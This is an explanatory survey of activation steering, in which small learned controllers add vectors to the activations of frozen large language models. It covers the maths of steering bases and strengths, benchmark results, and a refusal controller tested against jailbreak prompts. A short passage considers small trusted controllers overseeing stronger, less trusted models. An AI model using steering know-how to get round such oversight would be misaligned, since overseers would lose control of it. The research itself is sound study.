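# Training Small Controllers to Steer Larger Language Models Through Their Activations

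## The set-up: a small controller and a large frozen model

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding vectors to its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The controller determines which vectors to add, how strongly and when, and the model it steers is called the target model. In the simplest case, the controller is a person who adjusts the steering by hand. Researchers have since replaced the person with a handful of learned numbers, with small neural networks and, in work closely related to activation steering, with other language models. Researchers don't yet know how small a controller can be, or how little information it can use, and still steer well.

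### Inside the target model

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes steering easy to understand. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. At any depth the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and information stays there until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for each possible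 next token. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a program can change the stream the same way, by adding a vector. If it adds one after layer 10, layer 11 receives only the sum, with no separate channel marking the addition as foreign. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) includes this in its definition of the technique, stating that the remaining layers process the modified state and produce the next-token probabilities from it.

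In 2019, Subramani and colleagues asked whether feeding a vector to a frozen LSTM, an older type of language model, could make it reproduce a chosen sentence exactly (described in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, 2026). Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). Most later steering builds on this method, which requires no training. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and subtracted the second recording from the first. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They multiplied the vector by a number, the strength, and added it while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". Without steering, the model wrote "you are the most disgusting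 thing I have ever seen". With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, put wedding words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

It is only partly clear why such a crude operation yields sensible text. Turner and colleagues took its success as evidence that models represent at least some concepts as directions. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors make a model refuse requests. Attention in a transformer determines which earlier tokens are used and, separately, what is copied from them. Freezing the choice of tokens during steering reduced the effect by only 8.83%, so these vectors work mainly through what attention copies. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025),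 researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifiers of computations the model already has. Turner and colleagues likewise doubted that their method could teach a new skill. On this view, a controller can do little more than bring out abilities the target model already has.

### Several vectors at once

Most interesting behaviour needs more than one direction. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, use the general form

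h′ = h + Va = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here h is the activation before steering, a list of d numbers, and h′ is the activation afterwards. V is a table with k columns, each a steering vector for one concept. Together, the columns are called the concept basis. The list a holds k strengths, one per vector. A strength of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative strength steers in the opposite direction.

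A toy case with d = 3 and k = 2 shows the whole mechanism. Let the activation be h = (1, 2, −1). Let v₁ = (1, 0, 1) stand for caution and v₂ = (0, 1, −1) for eagerness to please. The controller picks a = (2, −1), more caution and less eagerness. Then

Va = 2·(1, 0, 1) − 1·(0, 1, −1) = (2, −1, 3)

h′ = (1, 2, −1) + (2, −1, 3) = (3, 1, 2)

Suppose this model can output only two words, "Sure" and "Sorry", and the second number is the score for "Sure" and the third is the score for "Sorry". Before steering, "Sure" scores 2 and "Sorry" scores −1, and the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives "Sorry" a probability of about 5%. After steering, "Sure" scores 1 and "Sorry" scores 2, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to about 73%.

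A fixed basis limits which shifts the controller can make. In the same example, every shift has the form (a₁, a₂, a₁ − a₂), so the controller can't change the third number alone. To make "Sorry" more likely, it must also raise the first number or lower the second, even if the model uses those numbers for other things. But a fixed basis also makes the search much smaller. Han and colleagues steer models whose activations have thousands of dimensions, and for reasoning tasks they use five vectors, one for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness and so on). Their controller therefore has to find only five numbers, while a free search for a new vector would have to find thousands.

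Strength does not act in proportion. In the toy model, halving both strengths gives "Sorry" 27% and doubling them gives it 99%: most of the change happens in the middle of the range. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this S-shape in real models. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept c, such as a persona it might adopt, against its complement c′, and write the belief after a prompt x as

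log odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term is the model's prior leaning, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Steering shifts the first and examples in the prompt build up the second, so their effects add. An additive model fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to five sets of yes-or-no persona questions predicted behaviour at steering strengths not used in the fit with a correlation of 0.98. This makes it harder for a controller to choose a strength, because one that does nothing after one prompt may flip the behaviour after another that already leans the same way.

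### What the controller sets

The full formula also labels the layer l and the token position t: h′ at (l, t) equals h at (l, t) plus V times a at (l, t). Steering therefore involves four choices: which vectors to use, how strongly to apply them, at which layers, and at which tokens. A controller that set a separate strength for each of five vectors at every layer and token would have to set 32,000 strengths for a 200-token answer from a 32-layer model. In practice, researchers fix most of the choices by hand and leave one or two to be learned.

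The choice of layer matters a good deal. Turner and colleagues reported that middle layers generally work best, but their wedding vector had its greatest effect at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers and a weaker effect at later ones. Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector only near the start of the prompt, while others add one at every token the model generates.

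Papers do not measure steering strength in a common unit. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes scaling each vector to length 1 before multiplying it, whereas Turner and colleagues multiplied the raw difference, usually by less than 15. At 100, their wedding vector produced babble about weddings. The same strength can also affect models differently. In the experiments of *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), Llama models often produced repetitive or empty output at high strengths, while Gemma models stayed stable even at 100. One suggested reason is that Gemma's residual stream holds larger numbers, so the same added vector is relatively smaller. A strength learned on one model is therefore of little use on another without some conversion.

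### Three kinds of controller

A controller follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the intervention it makes. Controllers differ most in what they observe.

A *fixed-setting controller* is a short list of learned numbers that takes no observations as input. In *Steer2Adapt*, for example, Han and colleagues find five strengths once for a task and then apply them to every input from that task. All the information in such a controller comes from the examples its designers used to choose the numbers.

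An *activation-reading controller* is a small network that takes the target's own activations as input. *Guiding Giants* (Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar, 2025) uses one that takes the activations at the last prompt token from the last third of the target's layers. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units turns them into an overall magnitude s and a weight wₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer l. The shift at layer l is s · wₗ · α · d, where d is a single fixed vector for refusal and α is a constant set to 2. The aim is for s to be near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the controller's dimensions give about 42 million parameters, or about 0.5% of the target's size.

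A *text-reading controller* is a separate language model, weaker than the target, that reads the prompt or the target's output as text and decides from it how to steer. This kind of controller is the hardest to find in the literature. The nearest case is in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B reads the record of a search agent's work, judges whether the agent has drifted from its goal, and intervenes if so. However, it intervenes with text, such as a guidance note, and does not change the target's activations. It is also stronger than its main target, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, because the researchers judged the controller's task difficult.

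In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained networks that produce a steering vector from a written instruction and the target's internal state. *SKILL2STEER* (2026) describes a network that turns a document explaining a skill into shifts at every layer of the target. Control experiments showed that these shifts conveyed a general habit of retrieving before answering, not the document's content. The evidence covers only one base model and one family of tasks, but it suggests that a controller can steer successfully without using most of the text it is given.

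### Two meanings of "weaker"

"Weaker" can mean that the controller has fewer parameters than the target, or that it understands less of the task. The two often go together, but not always. Shen and colleagues also tried their controller on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 scored 35.4 on the search questions without the controller and 41.3 with it. Qwen3-8B, which is about half the size of Phi-4, scored 42.7, so the scores give no reason to think it understood the task less well.

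The two meanings differ most for controllers that read activations. The network in *Guiding Giants* is tiny, but it reads the activations of an 8-billion-parameter target that has already processed the request. It only has to detect from those activations whether the request is harmful, rather than work that out from the words. A 42-million-parameter language model reading the same request as text would have to understand it without the target's help, and would probably do so badly. So when an activation-reading controller succeeds, that is good evidence that steering takes few parameters, but almost no evidence that an overseer who understands less than the target can steer it well.

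A controller that reads the target's activations cannot distinguish between two situations that the target represents in the same way. A controller that reads text does not have this limitation, but it must rely entirely on its own ability to interpret the text.

### Why use one

The most obvious reason to train a small controller and leave the large model frozen is that it can take little data and computing. Hegazy and colleagues trained their controller on one consumer graphics card, and Han and colleagues need only a handful of examples and no gradient computation. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) collects more cases in which steering adapted a model with little data and less computing than the alternatives.

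A second advantage is that the large model's weights stay frozen, so whoever runs it can switch the controller off to restore the original model, or use different controllers for different jobs. Steering this way requires access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally do not give to outsiders, so independent experiments mostly use models whose weights anyone can download.

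Researchers can also inspect the settings. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and alter the inner variables of a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. Five named strengths are easier to read than billions of changed weights. But they are only as informative as their names, and it is not obvious what a positive setting for extraversion means when a model is writing code.

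The most important hope for safety is that a small model that people have tested thoroughly and trust could control a stronger, less trusted one. A controller that reads activations relies on the representations of the model it is supposed to control, while one that reads text may not be able to interpret what the stronger model is doing. Both designs also make safety depend heavily on one small component.

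### What feedback the training needs

Nobody knows in advance the right strengths for a given prompt, so training methods differ in what they use instead. Hegazy and colleagues label each training prompt as harmful or benign, and the label directly determines the magnitude the controller should have produced. Han and colleagues also use examples with known answers, but those answers don't specify the right strengths. They use the answers to score the target's behaviour under one setting, and the search then moves to another.

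A controller that acts repeatedly gets less feedback per action. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) choose among several steering policies at every turn of a programming task, which may run from 10 turns to more than 200. The reward, the score the controller is meant to raise, arrives only once, at the end, and does not show which choices produced it.

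| Feedback | What the trainer must supply | Usual method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The right controller output, or a class that implies it, for each prompt | Supervised learning | Hegazy and colleagues |
| A score for each fixed setting | One number for how the target does under a given list of strengths | Bayesian optimization | Han and colleagues |
| A reward for each choice | One number after every choice, for the chosen option only | Bandit algorithms | Pick one vector per question, then grade the answer |
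| A reward for a whole sequence | One number after many choices | Reinforcement learning, or bandits adapted to summed rewards | Shen and colleagues; Luan and colleagues |

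## Building the set of directions the controller can use

Designers have to choose the concept basis, the set of directions a controller can use, before the controller can learn how strongly to apply each one. Most steering vectors come from contrasts between prompts. Others come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

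Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one word from those for another. A single pair makes a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment and all of the difference ends up in the result. Averaging over many examples cancels much of what is incidental. The mean difference is

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ᵢ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻ⱼ

Here h⁺ᵢ are the activations at one layer for n₊ texts that show the concept, and h⁻ⱼ are the activations for n₋ texts that do not. The formula doesn't need matched pairs, but they are useful for checking the final vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the average similarity is low, no single vector fits the examples well.

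The main methods can produce different directions from the same data. For example, suppose four pairs of texts for a formal tone give the activation differences (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, −2), perhaps because two pairs add courtesies and two add long words.

- The mean difference is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity to each of the four is only 0.45.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. It gives (0, 1), because the differences vary only in their second number.
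- Clustering sorts the differences into groups and averages each group. It gives two vectors, (1, 2) and (1, −2).

A designer who wants a single control for formality would use the mean, and one who wants to control courtesy and vocabulary separately would use the clusters. The PCA direction increases either courtesy or formal vocabulary and decreases the other. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone has to test which one it increases.

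Published comparisons have not established which construction method is best. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and PCA on positive-minus-negative differences did best. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses mean differences and describes the best method as still unclear. Studies that test clustered directions against the other methods are hard to find.

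How well a steering vector works depends heavily on where in the text researchers read the activations. Ye and colleagues scored vectors by the share of answers that showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour averaged 0.476, while vectors averaged over answers that already displayed it scored 0.198. Their explanation is that the model is about to produce the behaviour at the last prompt token. They then subtracted the activation for the same unfinished conversation without the instruction and examples, which removes the question's own contribution. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score of mean vectors from 0.601, with ordinary negative examples, to 0.863. All these scores use the best layer and strength found for each vector, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

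### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled text. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Row i of W_dec is the direction that feature i contributes to the activation, so it can serve as a steering vector. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The SAE provides thousands of candidate directions without the need for contrasting prompts.

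It is hard to know what each direction does. A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, but adding the feature's direction can make the model write something else. Chalnev and colleagues found a feature that activates on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write years.

They addressed this by measuring how 50,000 vectors changed the model's text and fitting a linear map from vectors to effects. They then used the map to build vectors that each target one feature with few side effects. On nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.360 on a 0-to-1 score that multiplies success by coherence, compared with 0.217 for mean differences and 0.129 for raw SAE directions.

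Some features hardly respond to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the share that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36.

### What a small basis can't reach

The shifts that a basis can produce form its span. The earlier vectors for caution, (1, 0, 1), and eagerness to please, (0, 1, −1), could not change the third number alone. The closest they come to the shift (0, 0, 1) is (1/3, −1/3, 2/3), using strengths of 1/3 and −1/3. This makes two-thirds of the intended change to the third number, but also changes the first two. More training can't supply the rest of the shift, because it lies outside the span.

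In a real model the gap can be much larger. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and five random directions would on average capture about 0.1% of the squared length of any shift. A small basis is therefore useful only if its designers pick directions that the task requires.

In return for limiting the controller to a few directions, designers get a smaller search. Five strengths with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, while 4,096 free numbers with ten possible values each make 10 to the power of 4,096. RISER, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, has a library of six vectors, about as many as Han and colleagues have in their basis.

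### How vectors interfere

Models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles, and some must overlap. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this as the superposition hypothesis.

Let v₁ = (1, 0) stand for formality and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for politeness. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The dot product of a shift with each vector measures how much the shift raises that concept. If the controller sets the strength to 2 for formality and 0 for politeness, it adds 2v₁, which raises formality by 2 but also raises politeness by 1.2. If it sets both strengths to 2, it adds 2v₁ + 2v₂ = (3.2, 1.6), which raises both concepts by 3.2 instead of 2.

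In general, the measured changes equal VᵀVa, where VᵀV is the table of dot products between every pair of vectors. To raise formality by 2 and leave politeness alone, the controller has to solve

a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 2

0.6a₁ + a₂ = 0

The solution is a = (3.125, −1.875). If the cosine similarity were 0.95, the strengths would have to be about 20.5 and −19.5, and a 5% error in the first would shift formality by about 1, half of the intended change. Nearly parallel vectors therefore require large strengths, and small percentage errors in those strengths cause large errors in the result.

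Designers can remove the overlap in advance. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, test this among other methods, using the formula

v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁

where v̂₁ is v₁ scaled to length 1. In the example, v₂⊥ = (0, 0.8), and adding it no longer changes formality. But adding v₁ still raises politeness as v₂ originally measured it. The result also depends on which vector comes first, since the first keeps everything the two share.

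### How strength behaves

Steering has no visible effect when its strength is too low and ruins the text when it is too high. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give the first theory of what happens in between. They analyse a simplified model that reproduces its training data perfectly and in which every token belongs to exactly one concept.

For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after texts with the concept, minus its average log probability after texts without it. In this model, steering with a mean difference at strength α changes the probabilities to

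p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α M(z))

where ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose a vector for joy has M = 1 for "happy", M = 2 for "ecstatic" and M = 0 for all other words.

| Strength | Other words | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

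The probability of "happy" rises at first, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. A token's probability rises only while its M exceeds the current average of M, and that average grows with the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of every token except those with the highest or lowest M rises to a single peak and then falls. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to 29%, 65%, 91% and nearly 100%, the same S-shape that Bigelow and colleagues found. The probabilities of unrelated concepts can also change if their representations overlap with the target's.

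The theory also predicts how much steering raises cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. When the strength α is small, the rise is α² times half the variance of M, while the effect on the concept grows in proportion to α. Halving a small strength therefore halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter. In tests on eleven models, cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape, and the frequency of the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shape. Exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token.

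At extreme strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing word scores, so a large enough steering vector makes everything else in it negligible. At a strength of 200, a vector for evil made "horrifying" and "murderous" likely next words.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the text does not degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the concept most within a fixed limit on lost quality. The effect peaks at different strengths for different prompts, which is an argument for a controller that reads the prompt or the activations.

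Their theory covers one vector at a time. If the same algebra extends to two, the harm from steering depends on the variance of a₁M₁ + a₂M₂. Two vectors that favour the same tokens then do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone, so strength limits that are safe for each vector alone may be unsafe for the pair.

Effective steering strengths can also be far larger than the changes a prompt causes in the model's activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors for two language tasks with the change in activation that a correct prompt causes at the same layer. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as that change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of the same length as the change had little effect. The researchers chose these two cases because steering worked well in them,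 so the ratios may not be typical.

### How well single vectors work

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large comparison of steering methods. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the target model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Each method's vector or settings came from these responses. The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions were used to select the strength, and the other five to score the steering at that strength.

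A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept scores 0.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. Mean differences scored 0.239 and SAE features scored 0.165. Two other vectors were trained on the example responses. ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and produce the concept at the same time, scored 0.543, while a vector trained only to make the responses more likely scored 0.026.

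How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered towards it. Linear probes, simple classifiers that learn a direction separating positive from negative examples, detected concepts about as well as mean differences did, but scored only 0.098 on steering. However, the two methods sometimes produce similar directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), mean-difference and classifier directions had average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four cases and 0.80 in the fourth.

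Later work has changed the ranking, since much of the SAEs' poor performance came from the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the SAE score. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using tags from Stack Exchange forums and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still steered better than their features, and it also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain came from easier concepts.

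Prompting has since lost first place too. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) recorded how a successful prompt changes the activations and trained a steering method to imitate those changes. The best version acts at every layer and computes a separate strength for each token from that token's activation, so it is itself a controller that reads activations.

| Method | Average in AxBench | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
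|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| One constant vector trained to imitate a prompt | – | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation at all layers, strength set per token | – | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The constant vector's result is the most useful for basis design. On the larger model, it scored nearly three times as high as a mean-difference vector at the same layer with the same steering formula. Its advantage was much smaller on the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 did better. HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues' network that generates a vector from an instruction, also scored slightly higher than prompting, with 0.742 on the smaller model and 1.091 on the larger.

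These scores need some caution. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench took its concepts from SAE features, which are often very narrow. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored the benchmark, requiring minimum ratings for fluency and relevance. Scores fell sharply once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest effects lost the most. On the smaller model, the imitation method likewise outscored prompting by expressing the concept more, but its responses were noticeably less relevant.

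### Style preferences and combined vectors

AxBench steers towards one concept at a time on general instructions. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 mean-difference vectors for writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, tuning the layer and strength of each. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the traits that worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the worst. They suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text in a familiar way. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token does not suit it.

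Many vectors also weakened when the task changed from short general questions to summaries and emails, more often for summaries. A few improved, notably the one for writing like a tweet. A vector that passes a test on general questions may therefore work poorly in a controller that handles summaries.

Adding a second vector lowered trait expression by 15.7 to 40.1 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination. Removing the overlap between vectors gave the smallest loss on Llama, but coherence was only 56 out of 100 there and 37 on Qwen. Scaling the vectors to length 1 and averaging them at layer 20 kept coherence at 76 and 88, and lowered trait expression by 20 to 23 points. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no trait expression.

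Part of this decline occurs because averaging four vectors gives each a quarter of the total strength, and the researchers did not retune the total as they added more. They also did not search for the best joint strengths, which a controller would be trained to find. They measured the decline using fixed rules for combining vectors, so it might be smaller with a trained controller.

### What to check before training a controller

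Designers can catch some weak vectors before generating any text. If the example pairs used to build a vector give different directions, designers can split the pairs into clusters or write better examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, across model families, vectors steer better when the positive and negative activations are further apart. Every vector should also have a known length. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales its vectors to length 1 so that the strength setting alone determines the size of the shift. This also makes a controller's settings comparable across concepts.

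Each vector must then be able to steer the target model on its own, on the kind of task the controller will face. Testing a vector at different strengths shows whether there is a range that brings out the concept without ruining the text, and the top of that range can cap the controller's setting. Pairs of vectors must also be tested together, because strengths that are safe separately can add up to an unsafe shift. Five vectors make only ten pairs, and a designer can drop or merge vectors that are nearly parallel.

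Coverage is the hardest property to establish because testing the vectors in the basis doesn't reveal which directions are missing. One way to check for a missing direction is to train a single unrestricted vector on the task and compare it with the best mixture of basis vectors. If the unrestricted vector does much better, the basis lacks a direction that the task needs.

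## Controllers trained on labelled examples

The simplest way to train a controller is on labelled examples. The controller produces an output, a loss measures how far that output is from the label, and gradient descent adjusts the controller's weights to lower the loss. A label can be a class for the prompt, such as "harmful", or a text that the target model should have written when steered. Class labels take less compute because the target only has to read each prompt once, while text labels require running the steered target at every training step.

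### Recognising harmful requests

Hegazy and colleagues use classes. They ran harmful and benign prompts through the frozen target, stored the activations and trained their controller on those alone. The harmful prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The loss is

L = (1/n_H) Σ (s(x) − 1)² + (1/n_B) Σ (s(x) − 0)²

Here s(x) is the overall magnitude that the controller computes from the activations x. The first sum runs over the n_H harmful prompts and the second over the n_B benign ones. If s(x) is 0.9 and 0.6 for two harmful prompts and 0.1 and 0.2 for two benign ones, the loss is 0.085 + 0.025 = 0.11.

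Hegazy and colleagues built the refusal direction that this magnitude scales from the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. They averaged the vectors for phrases such as "I cannot" and subtracted the average for phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course".

They tested the controller on toxic requests from ToxicChat and on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o judged whether the model had refused. For harmless prompts they used AlpacaEval, where a win rate of 50% against the unsteered model is a tie. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where α is the constant that multiplies every shift:

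| Setting | ToxicChat refusals | Jailbreak refusals | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.0% | 12.2% | 50.0% |
| Full controller, α = 2 | 93.0% | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| Every layer weight fixed at 0.5 | 71.8% | 58.6% | 48.3% |
| Full controller, α = 1 | 68.7% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Full controller, α = 4 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 42.1% |

Refusals also rose on AdvBench, a third set of harmful requests, and in two other target models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The models mostly kept their general ability. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.6% to 77.1%, and its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.0% to 60.8%. Mistral-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell more, from 69.8% to 65.4%, the largest drop among the four steering methods compared.

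None of these tests uses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, so the rate of false refusals is unknown. At α = 4, however, the win rate fell to 42.1%. Because α multiplies s, raising α can't affect a prompt whose s is exactly 0, so the controller must give some harmless prompts a magnitude above zero. This suggests that the rate of false refusals isn't zero.

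Another concern is that the harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, so the controller can lower its loss by detecting any difference between them, including style. High refusal rates on ToxicChat don't rule this out, since a controller that steered the model to refuse every prompt unlike an Alpaca instruction would also produce them.

Fixing the layer weights at 0.5 lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points on each benchmark. Hegazy and colleagues conclude that the controller learns which layers to steer, but their loss contains only s and does not reward good layer weights. They argue that the network learns the weights implicitly, through the hidden layer that also produces s. As the loss is written, though, gradient descent never adjusts the final connections that produce the layer weights, so those connections keep their random starting values. Such connections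 would tend to give weights near 0.5 on average, and the measured average was 0.509. The uneven weights did help in this experiment, but that may have been chance. Training several controllers from different random starts would show whether it was.

### Writing a new vector from a description

Sun and colleagues train HyperSteer, a network that turns a description of the wanted behaviour, such as writing in C++ syntax, into a steering vector. Each label is an example answer that follows both the prompt and the description, and the loss is low when the steered target model assigns that answer a high probability. Gradients pass back through the frozen target into HyperSteer. The training data, from AxBench, cover about 16,000 descriptions.

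HyperSteer is almost as large as the model it steers. For Gemma-2-2B, it has 0.998 times as many parameters as the target. It starts as a copy of the target with the last few layers removed, plus extra connections that read the target's activations. Much of its size may be unnecessary. In a small test on ten concepts, cutting it from 20 blocks to 2 lowered the score from 0.733 to 0.707 on descriptions it had trained on, and from 0.623 to 0.549 on new ones.

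Each tenfold increase in the number of training descriptions improves HyperSteer's performance on new descriptions by about the same amount. Training on more descriptions also reduces the compute needed per description. ReFT-r1, the best steering method in the original AxBench comparison, trains a separate vector for each concept, using the same compute each time. Sun and colleagues' fitted curve suggests that HyperSteer needs less compute per concept than ReFT-r1 above about 280 descriptions.

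When trained on all 16,000 descriptions, HyperSteer scored higher on unseen descriptions than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it had trained on (0.608 against 0.509 on the smaller model). It still scored well below prompting on unseen descriptions.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) closed that gap in *Beyond Steering Vector* with a controller, FLAS, that has 97.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B. HyperSteer has more than 26 times as many. FLAS moves each token's activation in three steps, recalculating the direction after each one. With a single step, its score on unseen descriptions fell from 1.015 to 0.837. FLAS first outperformed prompting at between 1,900 and 5,500 training descriptions and was still improving at 16,000.

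| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

"Seen" and "unseen" refer to the descriptions; the prompts were new in every case. HyperSteer performs much better when it reads the target model's activations, which suggests that the best vector for a concept depends on the prompt.

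*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, and added measures of knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety to AxBench's three scores. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. When the prompts were in other languages, HyperSteer kept 57% of its gain on the smaller model and FLAS kept 43%, while prompting kept all of its gain.

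### A fixed basis or free vectors

A controller that writes its own vectors can produce any direction, including one for a request nobody anticipated, whereas a controller with a fixed basis can only combine the vectors in that basis. Its designers have to add any direction that those combinations can't produce.

People can't easily check what a controller does when it generates its own steering vectors. Five strengths attached to named concepts are easy to log and cap, but a generated vector for Gemma-2-2B is 2,304 unnamed numbers. The best version of HyperSteer generates a new vector for every prompt, so designers can't test every vector, or every pair of vectors, in advance. Sun and colleagues examined 2,500 generated vectors and found no geometric structure among those for the same concept. Vectors for different concepts partly resembled each other, and the researchers attribute this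 to similarities in the wording of the prompts.

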